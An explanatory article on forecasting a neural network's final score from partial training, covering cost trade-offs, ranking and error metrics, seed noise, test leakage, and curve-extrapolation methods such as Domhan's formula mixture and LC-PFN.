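# Predicting a model's performance on a dataset before or without fully training it

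## The prediction problem and how a prediction is scored

In machine learning, performance prediction means estimating the score a model would reach on a dataset after full training, using less computation than that training would take. Researchers use the estimates to abandon unpromising runs and to choose among network designs or training datasets. This can save a lot of computation. *Accelerating Neural Architecture Search Using Performance Prediction* (Baker, Gupta and colleagues, 2017) cites an automated design search that trained 12,800 image classifiers and used 10,000 GPU-days (a GPU-day is one graphics processor working for a day). The search used almost all of those classifiers only for their final accuracy.

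A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training changes the weights step by step so that the network's outputs on a set of examples, the training data, come closer to the right answers. One pass through the training data is called an epoch. Practitioners keep two other sets of examples out of training. They use the validation data to compare models and save the test data for the final measurement, because a model chosen for its score on certain examples tends to do better on those examples than on new ones.

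The architecture of a network is its arrangement of layers and connections. Hyperparameters are settings that training does not adjust, such as the learning rate (the size of each step) and the batch size (the number of examples per step). A configuration is a choice of architecture and hyperparameters, fixed before training begins. A run is the training of one model with one configuration on one dataset, and a sweep is a group of runs that differ in a few chosen settings.

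Let f(a) be the score of configuration a after full training, with higher scores better. The aim is usually to find the a with the highest f(a), but each evaluation of f can take hours or much longer. A performance predictor is a second function, f′(a), that takes less compute to evaluate than f and agrees with it. *How Powerful are Performance Predictors in Neural Architecture Search?* (White, Zela and colleagues, 2021) compares 31 predictors and defines a predictor as any function that predicts the final accuracy of architectures, or just their ranking, without fully training them. Some predictors therefore give an accuracy in percent, while others give a number on an arbitrary scale that is useful only for sorting. The score to predict is usually the validation score, because people use it to choose configurations.

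### Training curves and sample-size curves

"Learning curve" has two meanings in this literature, and Mohr and van Rijn (2022), in *Learning Curves for Decision Making in Supervised Machine Learning*, give a notation that distinguishes them. C(a, s, t) is the score of configuration a after t epochs of training on s examples, averaged over random draws of the training data and the randomness of training. A training curve (their "iteration learning curve") shows C(a, s, t) as t grows with s fixed. A sample-size curve (their "observation learning curve") shows the score after full training, C(a, s), as s grows.

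A training curve tracks a model as it goes over the same examples repeatedly, so it shows how much a configuration can extract from a fixed amount of data, whereas a sample-size curve shows how performance changes as the amount of data grows. The level at which a training curve flattens is a single point on the sample-size curve, so a flat training curve is not evidence that more data wouldn't help.

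Nobody can observe C directly, because it is an average over every possible training set and over the whole population of examples. A real curve is a noisy sample of C at a few points. According to Mohr and van Rijn, researchers usually assume that the noise is Gaussian and that its size may vary along the curve. This noise comes from the data split and the randomness of training, and they distinguish it from the uncertainty in a fitted curve's estimate of the average. More observations reduce the uncertainty in the estimate but not the noise in any single future run.

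"Early stopping" also has more than one meaning. It can mean halting a run because its validation score has stopped improving, or has begun to fall while the training score still rises. The latter pattern is overfitting, in which the model learns peculiarities of the training examples that do not carry over to new ones. The practitioner keeps the model, and the decision does not depend on other runs. The phrase can also mean abandoning a run and discarding its model because its final score will probably not beat the best score found so far, even if the run is still improving fast. Mohr and van Rijn call this early discarding, whereas Baker and colleagues call their version early stopping; "forecast-based stopping" is a less ambiguous name. White and colleagues use "early stopping" in a third sense, for a simple predictor that trains every candidate for half the normal number of epochs and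 takes the accuracy at that point as the prediction.

### Sources of information and their cost

A predictor needs evidence about the configuration, and the compute it uses depends mostly on which evidence that is. White and colleagues describe every predictor by two routines: an initialization that runs once, and a query that runs for each new candidate. Set-up compute is the compute used by the initialization, and query compute is the compute used by each query.

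| Evidence | Set-up cost | Query cost |
|---|---|---|
| The first part of the run's own training curve | None | Minutes or hours of training |
| Finished runs of other configurations | Often hundreds of full trainings | Under a second |
| The untrained network, usually with one batch of data | None | Seconds |
| Runs of smaller models or on less data | The small runs, plus fitting a formula | Very little |
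| A written description of the experiment | None, given an existing language model | One call to the model |

Many methods combine rows. Baker and colleagues trained their predictor on 100 finished runs and then gave it the first quarter of each new training curve, so it required compute for set-up and substantial compute for each query. A large set-up is worthwhile when there are many queries to spread it over. Suppose someone has 1,000 candidates. The predictor needs 100 full trainings for set-up and a quarter of a training for each of the other 900 candidates, which is equivalent to 325 full trainings in total. Training every candidate halfway and comparing the results takes the equivalent of 500. With only 200 candidates, the predictor takes 125 and training every candidate halfway takes 100. The two plans require equal compute at 300 candidates.

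The right balance between compute and accuracy can also shift during a project. White and colleagues suggest making rough, low-compute estimates of many architectures early in a search, then using more compute to make more accurate estimates of fewer architectures later.

### Measuring the error and the ranking

A predictor's estimates can be close to the true scores yet useless for choosing among configurations, and large errors don't rule out perfect choices. For example, two predictors, P and Q, could each estimate the scores of the same four configurations.

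| | Config. 1 | Config. 2 | Config. 3 | Config. 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True accuracy | 90 | 91 | 92 | 93 |
| Predictor P | 91.7 | 91.6 | 91.5 | 91.4 |
| Predictor Q | 80 | 81 | 82 | 83 |

The mean absolute error is the average distance between the predicted and true scores, in the units of the score. For P the distances are 1.7, 0.6, 0.5 and 1.6, which average 1.1 points. For Q every distance is 10, so P looks about nine times as good on this measure.

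Kendall's tau compares two rankings over all pairs of configurations. A pair is concordant if the predictor and the true scores put it in the same order, and discordant if they put it in opposite orders. Tau is the number of concordant pairs minus the number of discordant pairs, divided by the sum of the two. Four configurations make six pairs. P orders all six incorrectly, so its tau is −1, and Q orders all six correctly, so its tau is 1.

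Regret is the best available score minus the score of the chosen configuration. Someone who trusts P trains configuration 1 and gets 90, a regret of 3 points, which is the largest possible in this example, while someone who trusts Q gets 93 and has no regret.

P's error is small because its forecasts stay near the middle of a narrow range. A constant forecast of 91.5 for all four configurations would have a mean error of 1.0, lower than P's, without distinguishing between them. This situation is common because the candidates people most want to compare are often within a point or two of each other.

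Predictors with the same tau can also differ in regret. A predictor that swaps only the two best configurations has a tau of 0.67 and a regret of 1, while one that swaps only the two worst has the same tau but a regret of 0. Tau gives every pair equal weight, regardless of its place in the ranking or how small the gap is between its scores. To reduce the effect of tiny gaps, *Surrogate NAS Benchmarks* (Zela, Siems and colleagues, 2020) uses a "sparse" tau, which rounds predicted accuracies to 0.1 of a point before comparing them.

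Papers often also report R², but the name is used for two quantities, so readers should check which one is meant. The first, the coefficient of determination, is one minus the ratio of the sum of squared prediction errors to the sum of squared deviations of the true scores from their mean. It is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for always predicting the mean, and negative for anything worse than that. The second is the square of the Pearson correlation between the predictions and the true scores. It lies between 0 and 1 and measures only how closely the two sets of values fit a straight line.

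In the example, the squared deviations of the true scores add up to 5. Q's squared errors add up to 400, so its coefficient of determination is 1 − 400/5, or −79. P's squared errors add up to 6.06, so its coefficient is 1 − 6.06/5, or about −0.21. Both have a squared correlation of 1, because each set of predictions forms a straight line when plotted against the true scores, even though P's line slopes the wrong way. The squared correlation does not penalize a constant bias or a complete reversal.

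Other fields have the same problem. *Quantitative Structure–Reactivity Relationships for Synthesis Planning*, a chemistry paper, finds no universal convention for the symbol and recommends that authors specify which quantity they report. Baker and colleagues state that they report the coefficient of determination. Their plots include only methods that reached a positive value, so a missing line means the method was tested but did not score above zero.

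### Comparing against the last value

A mean absolute error is hard to interpret without knowing how much the score will change. An error of 0.05 is small for a loss that will fall by 2 but large for one that will fall by 0.01. The natural comparison is the last-value baseline, which predicts that the final score will equal the latest score observed. This baseline is weak when much of the change is still to come, and Baker and colleagues found it viable only for configurations close to convergence. It can be hard to beat on a flat or very noisy curve.

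The skill score turns this comparison into one number. *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of forecasts for language-model training runs, divides a forecast's mean absolute error on each run by the error of the last-value baseline on the same run. It then takes the geometric mean of these ratios and subtracts it from one. A score of 0 means the forecast did as well as the baseline, 1 means it was perfect, and a negative score means it did worse than repeating the last value.

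Their worked example has two runs on which the baseline's error is 0.20. The forecast's errors are 0.05 and 0.30, which gives ratios of 0.25 and 1.5, a geometric mean of 0.61 and a skill of 0.39. Adding up the errors first would give 0.35 for the forecast against 0.40 for the baseline, an improvement of only 12.5%. The geometric mean keeps a run with a large loss scale from dominating the result, and a halved error on one run cancels a doubled error on another. Its drawback is that the ratio is undefined when the baseline's error is zero. Zhao and colleagues had to exclude 17 of their 150 reinforcement-learning runs because the logged series never changed after the observed part, which made the baseline exactly right.

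### Scoring a forecast that includes its uncertainty

Some predictors give a probability distribution for the model's final score. A standard way to evaluate such a forecast is log-likelihood, the logarithm of the probability density it assigned to the score the model got. For a Gaussian forecast with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and an observed score y, the log-likelihood is −½ log(2πσ²) − (y − μ)²/(2σ²), and higher is better. The first term penalises wide forecasts, and the second penalises misses, more heavily when the forecast is narrow.

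Suppose a normal forecast has a mean of 91 and the run scores 92. The log-likelihood is about −1.4 with a standard deviation of 1, −2.5 with a standard deviation of 5, and −48.6 with a standard deviation of 0.1. The penalty for a vague forecast is modest, but a single confident miss can outweigh dozens of good forecasts in an average, so it is worth checking whether a poor mean log-likelihood comes from a few runs or from all of them. The log-likelihood also depends on the units of the score because it uses a density, so values for accuracy in percent are not comparable with values for accuracy as a fraction.

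### Which decision needs which measure

Regret is the measure that matters when choosing one configuration to train. Tau is a reasonable substitute when the predictor will guide a long search with many comparisons. Zela and colleagues point out that multiplying every score by a constant doesn't change the solution most architecture-search algorithms reach, so they treat the ranking as one of the most important things to predict correctly. In the example above, Q is the predictor to use for either purpose.

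Stopping runs is different because it compares a prediction with a score that a finished run has reached. Suppose an earlier run ended at 90.5. All of Q's predictions are below that, so a rule that abandons every run with a lower forecast would abandon all four configurations, including the three that would have beaten 90.5. All of P's predictions are above it, so the same rule would let all four finish, wasting one training run without losing any of the three better ones. A predictor used for stopping needs to predict the level of the scores accurately, and preferably give a reliable probability that a run will fall short, so log-likelihood is a better guide than tau. Q's offset is regular enough to correct easily after a few runs have finished. P's reversed order is harder to correct, because the scores are so close together that it may not show up in a few finished runs.

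Mean absolute error suits someone who needs the predicted score itself, for instance to decide whether any model in a planned sweep will be accurate enough for its purpose. Skill scores are for comparing forecasters across runs with different metrics and scales. They can understate how useful a forecaster is for choosing between runs. In a simulation by Zhao and colleagues, an error shared by all the runs in a sweep lowered the skill score but didn't change the order of the runs.

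### The limit set by random seeds

A random seed, the number that initialises a program's random-number generator, typically determines a model's starting weights and the order of its training examples. Training the same configuration with two different seeds gives two different scores, so f(a) is, strictly speaking, a random quantity, and part of it is unpredictable.

*On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (Jordan, 2023) measured how much accuracy varies between runs of the same configuration. It used CIFAR-10, a standard set of small labelled images, with 60,000 runs at each of several training lengths. After 64 epochs, the average accuracy was 94.42%, the standard deviation was 0.15 points, and the best run beat the worst by 1.4 points. *Torch.manual_seed(3407) is all you need* (Picard, 2021) likewise concluded that the variance is not very large but that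 outlier seeds are surprisingly easy to find.

Jordan then asked whether lucky seeds give better models. He split the 10,000 test images into two halves and took the quarter of runs that did best on one half. On the other half, those runs were only 0.02 points better than average. The networks made nearly independent errors on different images, so most of the spread came from which images happened to be in the test set. He estimated that the variance in accuracy on the underlying population of images was about 20 times smaller than on the test set, which puts the real differences between these runs at roughly 0.03 points.

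This does not hold for all training. Jordan found substantial real differences between runs after only 4 epochs, and when the large version of the language model BERT was fine-tuned (trained further). *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), a study of language-model fine-tuning, found that the variance from training was roughly twice as large as the error bar that papers usually quote, which reflects only the sampling of test questions. For Jordan's 64-epoch runs, that error bar comes to about 0.23 points, which is larger than the standard deviation of 0.15 points between seeds. The noise therefore has to be measured for each kind of training.

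Even a small spread in accuracy between seeds can substantially change the ranking of similar candidates. *NAS evaluation is frustratingly hard* (2019) trained 32 randomly drawn architectures with two seeds each. Accuracy changed by only 0.13 points on average, yet Kendall's tau between the two rankings was 0.48. *Heed the Noise in Performance Evaluations in Neural Architecture Search* (2022) shows that the top-ranked architecture can also change with the seed.

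No predictor can therefore reach a tau of 1 against scores from single runs. *NAS-Bench-x11 and the Power of Learning Curves* (Yan, White and colleagues, 2021) points out that this is true even of an oracle, and reports the agreement between repeated trainings as a reference. If accuracies and noise are both normally distributed, we can estimate a rough ceiling for the 32 architectures. A tau of 0.48 between seeds corresponds to a correlation of sin(0.48 × π/2), about 0.68. For an oracle that gave the exact expected accuracies, the only noise would be in the single-run scores, so its correlation with them would be the square root of 0.68, about 0.83. This converts back to a tau of about 0.62. A predictor that scored 0.6 on such a test would be nearly perfect, though with only 32 architectures the ceiling itself is uncertain.

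A full training run is also an imperfect predictor of the expected score. Zela and colleagues tested this on NAS-Bench-101, a published table of results for some 423,000 architectures, each trained three times. They used the result of one seed to predict the average of the other two and were off by 0.45 points on average. A neural network fitted to the same single-seed results was off by about 0.34 points. Similar architectures tend to perform similarly, so the fitted model could average out some of the noise in each table entry. Repeating each training would also help, because the error of a table entry falls with the square root of the number of runs. Regret in particular should use scores averaged over several seeds, since the highest of many single-run scores is usually partly due to luck.

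### Keeping related runs together in a test

A predictor that learns from past runs must be tested on runs outside its training data. Picking the test runs at random is not enough, because some runs are closely related. Runs in one sweep may differ only in learning rate or seed and follow almost the same curve, and a run that resumes from another's saved weights shares part of its history. If one of two related runs is in the training data and the other is in the test set, the predictor can succeed by nearly copying the result it has already seen.

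Zhao and colleagues measured the effect of this leak. One of their predictors finds the five past runs whose early curves look most like the new run's and averages how they continued. Its skill was 0.85 when the pool included other runs from the test run's own sweep, and fell to 0.57 without them. LC-PFN, a curve extrapolator that uses no past runs from the pool, scored 0.62, so the leak changed which method appeared to be better.

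Another predictor, a neural network called NCPL, fell from 0.79 to 0.28 when the sweep was removed from its training data, but scored 0.46 in a stricter test that removed everything from the test run's source. The researchers traced most of the rise from 0.28 to 0.46 to seed noise in training NCPL itself. For three of the five groups of test runs, the two versions had learned from exactly the same data and still differed.

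Whoever builds the test has to find the groups first. Zhao and colleagues replaced the numbers in run names with placeholders, so that runs differing only in a learning rate, width, seed or date fell into one family. Where names were missing, they compared configurations, ignoring the settings that a sweep usually varies. They also put runs that continue or branch off one another on the same side of the split. When computing confidence intervals, they resampled such runs as a block, because ten near-copies provide less evidence than ten independent runs.

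How much to hold out depends on the intended use. A laboratory filling in the gaps of a half-finished sweep will have sibling runs available, so a test that includes them is appropriate. For a new project, a fair test removes the whole sweep, and for a predictor bought from elsewhere, perhaps the whole source. The inputs also need care, because they can include information from after the moment of prediction. For the community-contributed runs in their benchmark, Zhao and colleagues had derived some settings from each run's complete learning-rate log. When they cut the log off at the moment of prediction, 118 of the 232 runs received a different label for the shape of their learning-rate schedule.

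## Extrapolating a partly finished training run

Most training curves rise quickly at first and then flatten. A simple way to forecast the end of a run is to fit a formula with that shape to the scores so far and evaluate it at the final epoch. One such formula is a power law with three unknown constants:

y = c − a·t^(−α)

Here y is the accuracy after t epochs and c is the ceiling that the curve approaches. The constant a is the distance below the ceiling at epoch 1, and α controls how fast that distance shrinks.

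Suppose a run has an accuracy of 0.50 at epoch 1, 0.70 at epoch 4 and 0.80 at epoch 16. Accuracy rises by 0.20 over the first fourfold increase in training and by 0.10 over the next. In a power law, each fourfold increase multiplies the gain by 4^(−α), so 4^(−α) = 0.5 and α = 0.5. Later gains would be 0.05, 0.025 and so on, adding up to another 0.10, so the ceiling c is 0.90 and a is 0.90 − 0.50 = 0.40. The forecast for epoch 100 is 0.90 − 0.40/√100 = 0.86.

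If the last measurement had been 0.81, the ratio of the gains would be 0.55, the ceiling 0.944 and the forecast 0.883. With 0.79, the forecast would be 0.838. An error of one point in a single measurement moves the forecast by more than two points and the ceiling by about four, and accuracy often fluctuates by a point between epochs.

The forecast also depends on the choice of formula. An exponential curve, y = c − a·e^(−κt), passes exactly through the same three original points as the power law, but it flattens at 0.80, which is 0.06 below the power law's forecast for epoch 100. The three measurements give no reason to prefer either formula, so a forecast needs an uncertainty estimate that covers both the noise in the measurements and the choice of curve.

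### A weighted mixture of eleven curves

*Speeding up Automatic Hyperparameter Optimization of Deep Neural Networks* (Domhan, Springenberg and Hutter, 2015) addressed both problems with a mixture of eleven formulas from earlier work.

| Name | Score at time t |
|---|---|
| pow3 | c − a·t^(−α) |
| pow4 | c − (a·t + b)^(−α) |
| exp4 | c − e^(−a·t^α + b) |
| Janoschek | α − (α − β)·e^(−κ·t^δ) |
| Weibull | α − (α − β)·e^(−(κt)^δ) |
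| MMF | α − (α − β)/(1 + (κt)^δ) |
| Hill3 | y_max·t^η/(κ^η + t^η) |
| log power | a/(1 + (t/e^b)^c) |
| ilog2 | c − a/log t |
| log log linear | log(a·log t + b) |
| vapor pressure | e^(a + b/t + c·log t) |

The combined curve is a weighted sum, f(t) = w₁f₁(t) + … + w₁₁f₁₁(t), and each measured score is f(t) plus Gaussian noise with variance σ². The formulas contain 36 constants, so with the eleven weights and the noise variance there are 48 unknowns. Domhan and colleagues had 60 measurements when they made the first forecast for a convolutional network (a standard design for images), two per epoch for 30 epochs. Many settings of the 48 unknowns fit such data almost equally well, so choosing only the best fit would hide most of the uncertainty.

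They used Bayesian inference instead, which starts from a prior (how plausible each setting is before the run begins) and reweights the settings by how well they fit the data. Their prior is nearly uniform but has two restrictions. All weights must be positive, so the combined curve flattens only once every component has. The curve must also be higher at the final step than at the first. Without these restrictions, the forecasts included curves that rise and then fall.

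The resulting distribution over 48 unknowns has no simple expression, so they sampled from it by Markov chain Monte Carlo. This method takes a random walk through possible settings of the unknowns, accepting or rejecting each step by rules that make it visit settings in proportion to their probability. The walk starts from the best separate fit of each formula, with equal weights. Each sampled setting gives one complete curve, and the forecast is the average of these curves at the final step.

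The samples also give the probability that the run will pass a target. Each sample implies a chance of passing, which is the chance that a normal variable with mean f(final step) and standard deviation σ exceeds the target. The probability is the average of these chances. For example, if three samples predict 0.84, 0.86 and 0.88, each with σ = 0.01, their chances of passing a target of 0.87 are 0.001, 0.159 and 0.841, which average to about 0.33. Domhan and colleagues used this probability to decide which runs to stop.

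Domhan and colleagues report that another group's method from about the same time, which pauses and resumes runs, did not yet work well for deep networks, possibly because it relied on one curve formula. Their own mixture of formulas is still in use. *Cost-aware Stopping and Benchmarking for Evolutionary Optimization* (2026) fits the mixture, with weights that sum to one, to the best value that an evolutionary search has found so far, and forecasts one iteration ahead.

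### Replacing the sampling with a trained network

The random walk is slow. Adriaensen, Rakotoarison and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Bayesian Learning Curve Extrapolation using Prior-Data Fitted Networks*, measured 103 seconds per forecast for their most accurate sampling setup, a long time if a user wants a new forecast after every epoch. Their alternative, LC-PFN, is a prior-fitted network, a transformer (the type of neural network behind most language models) trained on artificial examples from a prior so that a single pass through it approximates the Bayesian answer.

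Such training needs a prior that a computer can sample from. Domhan's flat prior can't be sampled because it has no bounds, and it gives almost all its weight to impossible curves, such as those with accuracies above 1. Adriaensen and colleagues therefore kept three formulas (pow3, Janoschek and ilog2) and gave every constant a proper distribution. They drew the weights uniformly between 0 and 1, chose a noise distribution that usually gives small values, and discarded any curve that left the range from 0 to 1 or ended below its starting value. Adding more formulas did not improve the predictions significantly. This may be partly because Domhan's formulas overlap. Weibull and Janoschek describe the same curves with the constants written differently, pow3 is pow4 with b = 0, and Hill3 is MMF with β = 0.

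Each training example for LC-PFN is an artificial curve of 100 points with a random cutoff. The network receives the points before the cutoff and, for each later point, outputs probabilities for 1,000 intervals. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability assigned to the interval containing the true value. Earlier work on prior-fitted networks proved that minimising this loss over many examples brings the output as close as possible to the exact Bayesian forecast. The largest version has 26 million parameters and trained on 10 million artificial curves, which took about eight hours on one graphics card. It can then forecast a new run without further training.

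On 10,000 new artificial curves, this version took 0.05 seconds per forecast and was more accurate than the random walk. With 10% of each curve visible, its average log-likelihood was 1.76 against 1.64, which means it gave the true value at a typical point about 12% more probability density. With 80% visible, the scores were 2.52 and 2.49. It was about 2,000 times faster than the random walk at these settings. The paper's headline speed-up of more than 10,000 times comes from a smaller network that takes 0.006 seconds and is about as accurate as the random walk. An infinitely long walk would give the exact answer, so the comparison is about compute. Adriaensen and colleagues estimated that the walk would need several hours per forecast to match LC-PFN's accuracy.

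Artificial curves match the prior by construction, so the harder test used 20,000 real curves, 5,000 from each of four public collections: LCBench (small networks on tabular data), NAS-Bench-201 (image classifiers), Taskset (recurrent networks on text) and PD1 (transformers on text and protein sequences). Some collections record a loss, which falls during training and can exceed 1, so their curves were first flipped and squeezed into the range from 0 to 1. LC-PFN ranked ahead of the random walk with the same prior on NAS-Bench-201, PD1 and the better Taskset runs, and about level with it on LCBench. The random walk with Domhan's original prior was clearly worse on three collections, but it was the best method on NAS-Bench-201 when only a small part of the curve was visible.

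These results are average ranks among three methods, so they don't measure how accurate any of the methods was. They also leave out the last-value baseline. For PD1, the rescaling used the best loss any run reached, which nobody knows in advance, although Adriaensen and colleagues expect a rough estimate to work as well. The per-curve results also include some large errors. On some LCBench runs that quickly reached near-perfect accuracy, LC-PFN forecast well from a short prefix but failed abruptly when given more of the curve.

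### Adding up the training losses

When the aim is only to rank candidates, a forecast of the final score may be unnecessary. Ru, Schut and colleagues (2020), in *Speedy Performance Estimation for Neural Architecture Search*, fit no curve at all. They add up the average training loss of every epoch so far and prefer the architecture with the lowest total:

TSE = L₁ + L₂ + … + L_T

TSE stands for training speed estimate, and L_t is the average loss over all batches in epoch t. The total is the area under the loss curve, so a network that learns quickly gets a low value. Calculating it takes almost no extra computation because training already produces these losses.

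One variant, TSE-E, adds up the losses from only the last E epochs. Another, TSE-EMA, includes every epoch but multiplies each loss by γ once for every epoch that has passed since. TSE-E can rank networks differently from the full sum. If network A has losses of 1.2, 0.8 and 0.7, and network B has losses of 1.8, 0.9 and 0.6, the full sums of 2.7 and 3.3 favour A, while TSE-E with E = 1 favours B. Ru and colleagues recommend E = 1 for TSE-E and γ = 0.999 for TSE-EMA. With that γ, a loss from 100 epochs ago keeps about 90% of its weight, so TSE-EMA is close to the full sum.

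The reasoning behind the method comes from Bayesian model selection, where a standard measure of a model's quality is the marginal likelihood, the probability the model assigns to the whole training set before it has learned anything. This can be calculated one example at a time, from how well the model predicts each example after learning from the previous ones. A model that predicts them well has a low total loss and a high marginal likelihood, which a known bound links to low error on new data. The argument holds for Bayesian updates that use each example once. Ordinary training revisits examples over many epochs, so the theory motivates summing the losses but doesn't guarantee that it works.

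In experiments on four families of image classifiers, Ru and colleagues limited every method to the first half of training and measured Spearman's correlation, a rank measure that runs from −1 to 1, like Kendall's tau. TSE-E and TSE-EMA ranked architectures better than validation accuracy at the same epoch did, and better than Baker and colleagues' regression, which needs 100 fully trained networks first. Summing the validation losses instead of the training losses worked less well, which supports the idea that training speed predicts final performance.

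Ru and colleagues tested the method only by comparing candidates trained with the same settings, and left comparisons across learning rates to future work. A setting such as dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, can raise the training loss without lowering the final accuracy, so sums from runs with different dropout rates are not comparable. The sums also stop being useful once networks overfit and their training losses approach zero. Ru and colleagues suggest watching as few as ten full runs to find the earliest epoch at which overfitting begins, and stopping the sum 90% of the way to that epoch. Near the end of training, validation accuracy is a better predictor than the sum.

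### Learning the shape of curves from earlier runs

Domhan's mixture and LC-PFN both depend on hand-chosen formulas. *Empirical Gaussian Processes* (Lin, Ament and colleagues, 2026) instead estimates the curve's shape from finished runs. A Gaussian process is a distribution over curves in which the values at any set of times are jointly normal, with a mean for each time and a covariance for each pair of times. Researchers normally pick a formula for the covariance, but Lin and colleagues calculate it from the past curves. The mean at each time is the average of those curves, and the covariance for two times is the average product of the curves' deviations from the mean at those times.

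In a small example, past runs averaged 0.70 at epoch 10 and 0.85 at epoch 50, with standard deviations of 0.05 and 0.04 and a correlation of 0.8 between the two epochs. A new run has 0.75 at epoch 10, one standard deviation above average. Its forecast for epoch 50 is 0.8 standard deviations above average, or 0.85 + 0.8 × 0.04 = 0.882. The standard deviation of the forecast is 0.04 × √(1 − 0.8²) = 0.024. The full method does the same with all the observed epochs at once and allows for measurement noise.

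Lin and colleagues tested the method on LCBench, which has 50-epoch training runs for 2,000 configurations on each of 35 datasets. For each dataset, they forecast 1,000 curves, using other curves from the same dataset as past runs. The method had lower errors than power-law fits, LC-PFN and the last-value baseline, especially when little of the curve was visible, and its uncertainty estimates were better. Its accuracy kept improving as the number of past curves grew.

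LC-PFN was at a disadvantage in this comparison because it had no past runs from the dataset. The result applies to someone who has already trained many configurations on the same data. A first run on new data has no past runs to average, and Lin and colleagues say that stronger assumptions about the curve may be necessary when past runs are scarce.

### Using the weights and gradients

A checkpoint, a copy of a network saved during training, contains far more information than the network's score. *Nowcasting Future Performance for Population Pruning in Survival-of-the-Fittest Training* (Städeli, Meynent and colleagues, 2026) tested whether that extra information improves forecasts, using checkpoints from nine collections of image classifiers. Some predictors received simple statistics of the weights, such as the mean, variance and percentiles. Others received a compressed version of the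 whole checkpoint, produced by a separate neural network called SANE. Most of the predictors also received the accuracy and loss so far.

They compared their predictors with LCNet, a neural network that forecasts from the learning curve alone. For accuracy five epochs ahead, the best predictor with weight statistics reduced the error relative to LCNet by a median of 21.5% across the nine collections. For final accuracy, the median reduction was 32% with weight statistics and 38% with SANE. These figures are probably somewhat optimistic because they come from the same validation runs used to select each predictor.

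The weights account for only part of these gains, and most of the improvement over LCNet came from a better model of the learning curve. Städeli and colleagues simulated repeatedly dropping the runs with the lowest forecasts, then measured the gap in final performance between the best remaining run and the best run in the original group. In the three collections with the most varied networks, this gap averaged 6.4 points when they ranked runs by current accuracy and 2.5 points when they used LCNet. It fell to 0.5 points with gradient-boosted trees (a sum of many small decision trees) that used only the accuracy and loss history, and to 0.17 points when the trees also used the weight statistics.

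In some of these collections, the networks differ mainly in width, and weight statistics can reveal the width, which may be enough to predict the final score. A fair test would give the curve-only predictor the configuration too. Städeli and colleagues acknowledge that they did not run this comparison.

*Predicting Deep Neural Network Training Outcomes from Early Training Telemetry* (Naik, Nguyen and Singh, 2026) uses measurements that are easier to log. One is the signal-to-noise ratio of the gradient, which is the direction and rate of change that training computes for each weight. This ratio is the size of a weight's average gradient over several batches divided by the gradient's standard deviation, averaged over up to 200,000 sampled weights. Another is how much the overall size of the weights has grown since the start of training. The data cover 23,788 runs of 15 epochs each, with three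 architectures on two image datasets.

After five epochs, adding these two measurements to the loss and training-accuracy curves raised R² for final accuracy by 0.005 to 0.060 across six combinations of architecture and dataset. All six gains were statistically clear, but the smallest would make no practical difference. The configuration was more informative. For one combination, adding four settings, such as the learning rate and batch size, to the curves reduced the mean error from about 7.5 points to 4.0.

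With everything included, R² reached 0.92 to 0.99 on held-out configurations. The runs range from useless to well trained, which makes a high R² easier to reach. For the ResNet-18 image classifier on CIFAR-10, R² was 0.964 but the mean error was 3.2 points, which is small enough to spot a bad run but too large to choose between two good ones. Naik and colleagues also note that some held-out configurations are probably very close to ones in the training data.

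### When a forecast beats the last value

All these methods compete with the last-value baseline. Hofmann and Mäder (2026), in *When does a network's training history predict its future learning*, measured how well such methods do against it at different points in a run. They trained small networks on 13 families of synthetic functions, in 1,560 runs of up to 240 epochs. Three neural forecasters, trained only on runs from other families, used each run's history to predict the logarithm of its final test error.

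After 12 epochs, the best history-based forecaster had a mean absolute error of 0.474, 30% lower than the 0.680 from repeating the current validation error. After 24 epochs the improvement was 21%. After 48 epochs, a fifth of the length of the longest runs, the errors were 0.316 and 0.319, and no history-based forecaster was distinguishable from the baseline. The networks and tasks were small, so forecasters will stop beating the baseline at a different point in other settings. But the pattern should be common, with forecasts most valuable early in a run, when their errors are also largest.

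### Learning-rate drops and warmup

Domhan's formulas are all smooth, but many training schedules cut the learning rate sharply at fixed epochs, and the accuracy then jumps. For example, a run might stay flat at 0.85 for twenty epochs, then rise to 0.92 after a tenfold cut at epoch 80. A curve fitted at epoch 79 would predict about 0.85, with narrow uncertainty because the formula fits the flat stretch so well. Domhan and colleagues did not test this case in their experiments with fully connected networks, where the learning rate was either constant or decayed gradually.

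Past runs help predict a new run if they used the same learning-rate schedule. If they all cut the learning rate at epoch 80, the average curve in an empirical Gaussian process would include the jump at that epoch. That average would put the jump in the wrong place for a run that cuts the rate at epoch 60, so anyone who changes the schedule needs to collect new runs or use a predictor that takes the schedule as an input.

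Warmup, which raises the learning rate gradually from a low value, causes the opposite problem at the start of training. A longer warmup can slow early progress but give a better model later, so short test runs make short warmups look too good. *Balancing Early Performance Sacrifices with Long-Term Gains* (2026) fits a formula for the loss to three short runs with different warmups, using checkpoints up to step 20,000 or 32,000, and then uses it to choose the warmup for runs of 50,000 to 128,000 steps. These choices had lower regret than reusing the best short run's warmup, whether that meant keeping the same number of steps or the same fraction of training.

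### Late rises and crossing curves

On NAS-Bench-201, many learning curves slow down and then speed up again, probably because the learning rate falls to zero along a cosine curve. An extrapolator that assumes ever-smaller gains mistakes the slow middle part for the approach to a ceiling and forecasts too low. LC-PFN's prior contains no curves like these. When Adriaensen and colleagues used LC-PFN to decide when to stop runs early, it failed on all three NAS-Bench-201 datasets, as did the common rule of stopping after several epochs without improvement.

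Training for longer before ranking networks does not always predict their final ranking better. In a collection of ResNet-18 networks of different widths, Städeli and colleagues compared the ranking at each epoch with the final ranking after 100 epochs. Kendall's tau fell from 0.81 at epoch 10 to 0.55 at epoch 50, then rose again. Changes in ranking matter less when the networks perform almost equally well. In a collection of networks that differed only in their random seeds, reversals with a gap of at least two points both before and after the reversal almost disappeared after the first few epochs.

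Existing remedies are partial. Domhan's wider set of formulas was the best option on NAS-Bench-201 when only a small part of the curve was visible, but each forecast took much more computation. Predictors that learn from runs in the same collection can learn the typical shape of that collection's curves. Adriaensen and colleagues list slow starts and double descent, in which test performance gets worse and then improves again, among the shapes a better prior should include.

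### Divergence

Training diverges when the weight updates become unstable and the loss shoots up, often until it is no longer a valid number. A prior that requires the final score to exceed the first one rules out divergence. Once a run has collapsed, its curve stays flat and is easy to forecast. On some Taskset tasks, up to 90% of the runs never improved much on the untrained network, and a few diverged almost at once. Adriaensen and colleagues reported good and bad Taskset runs separately because otherwise the test would mostly reward predicting constants.

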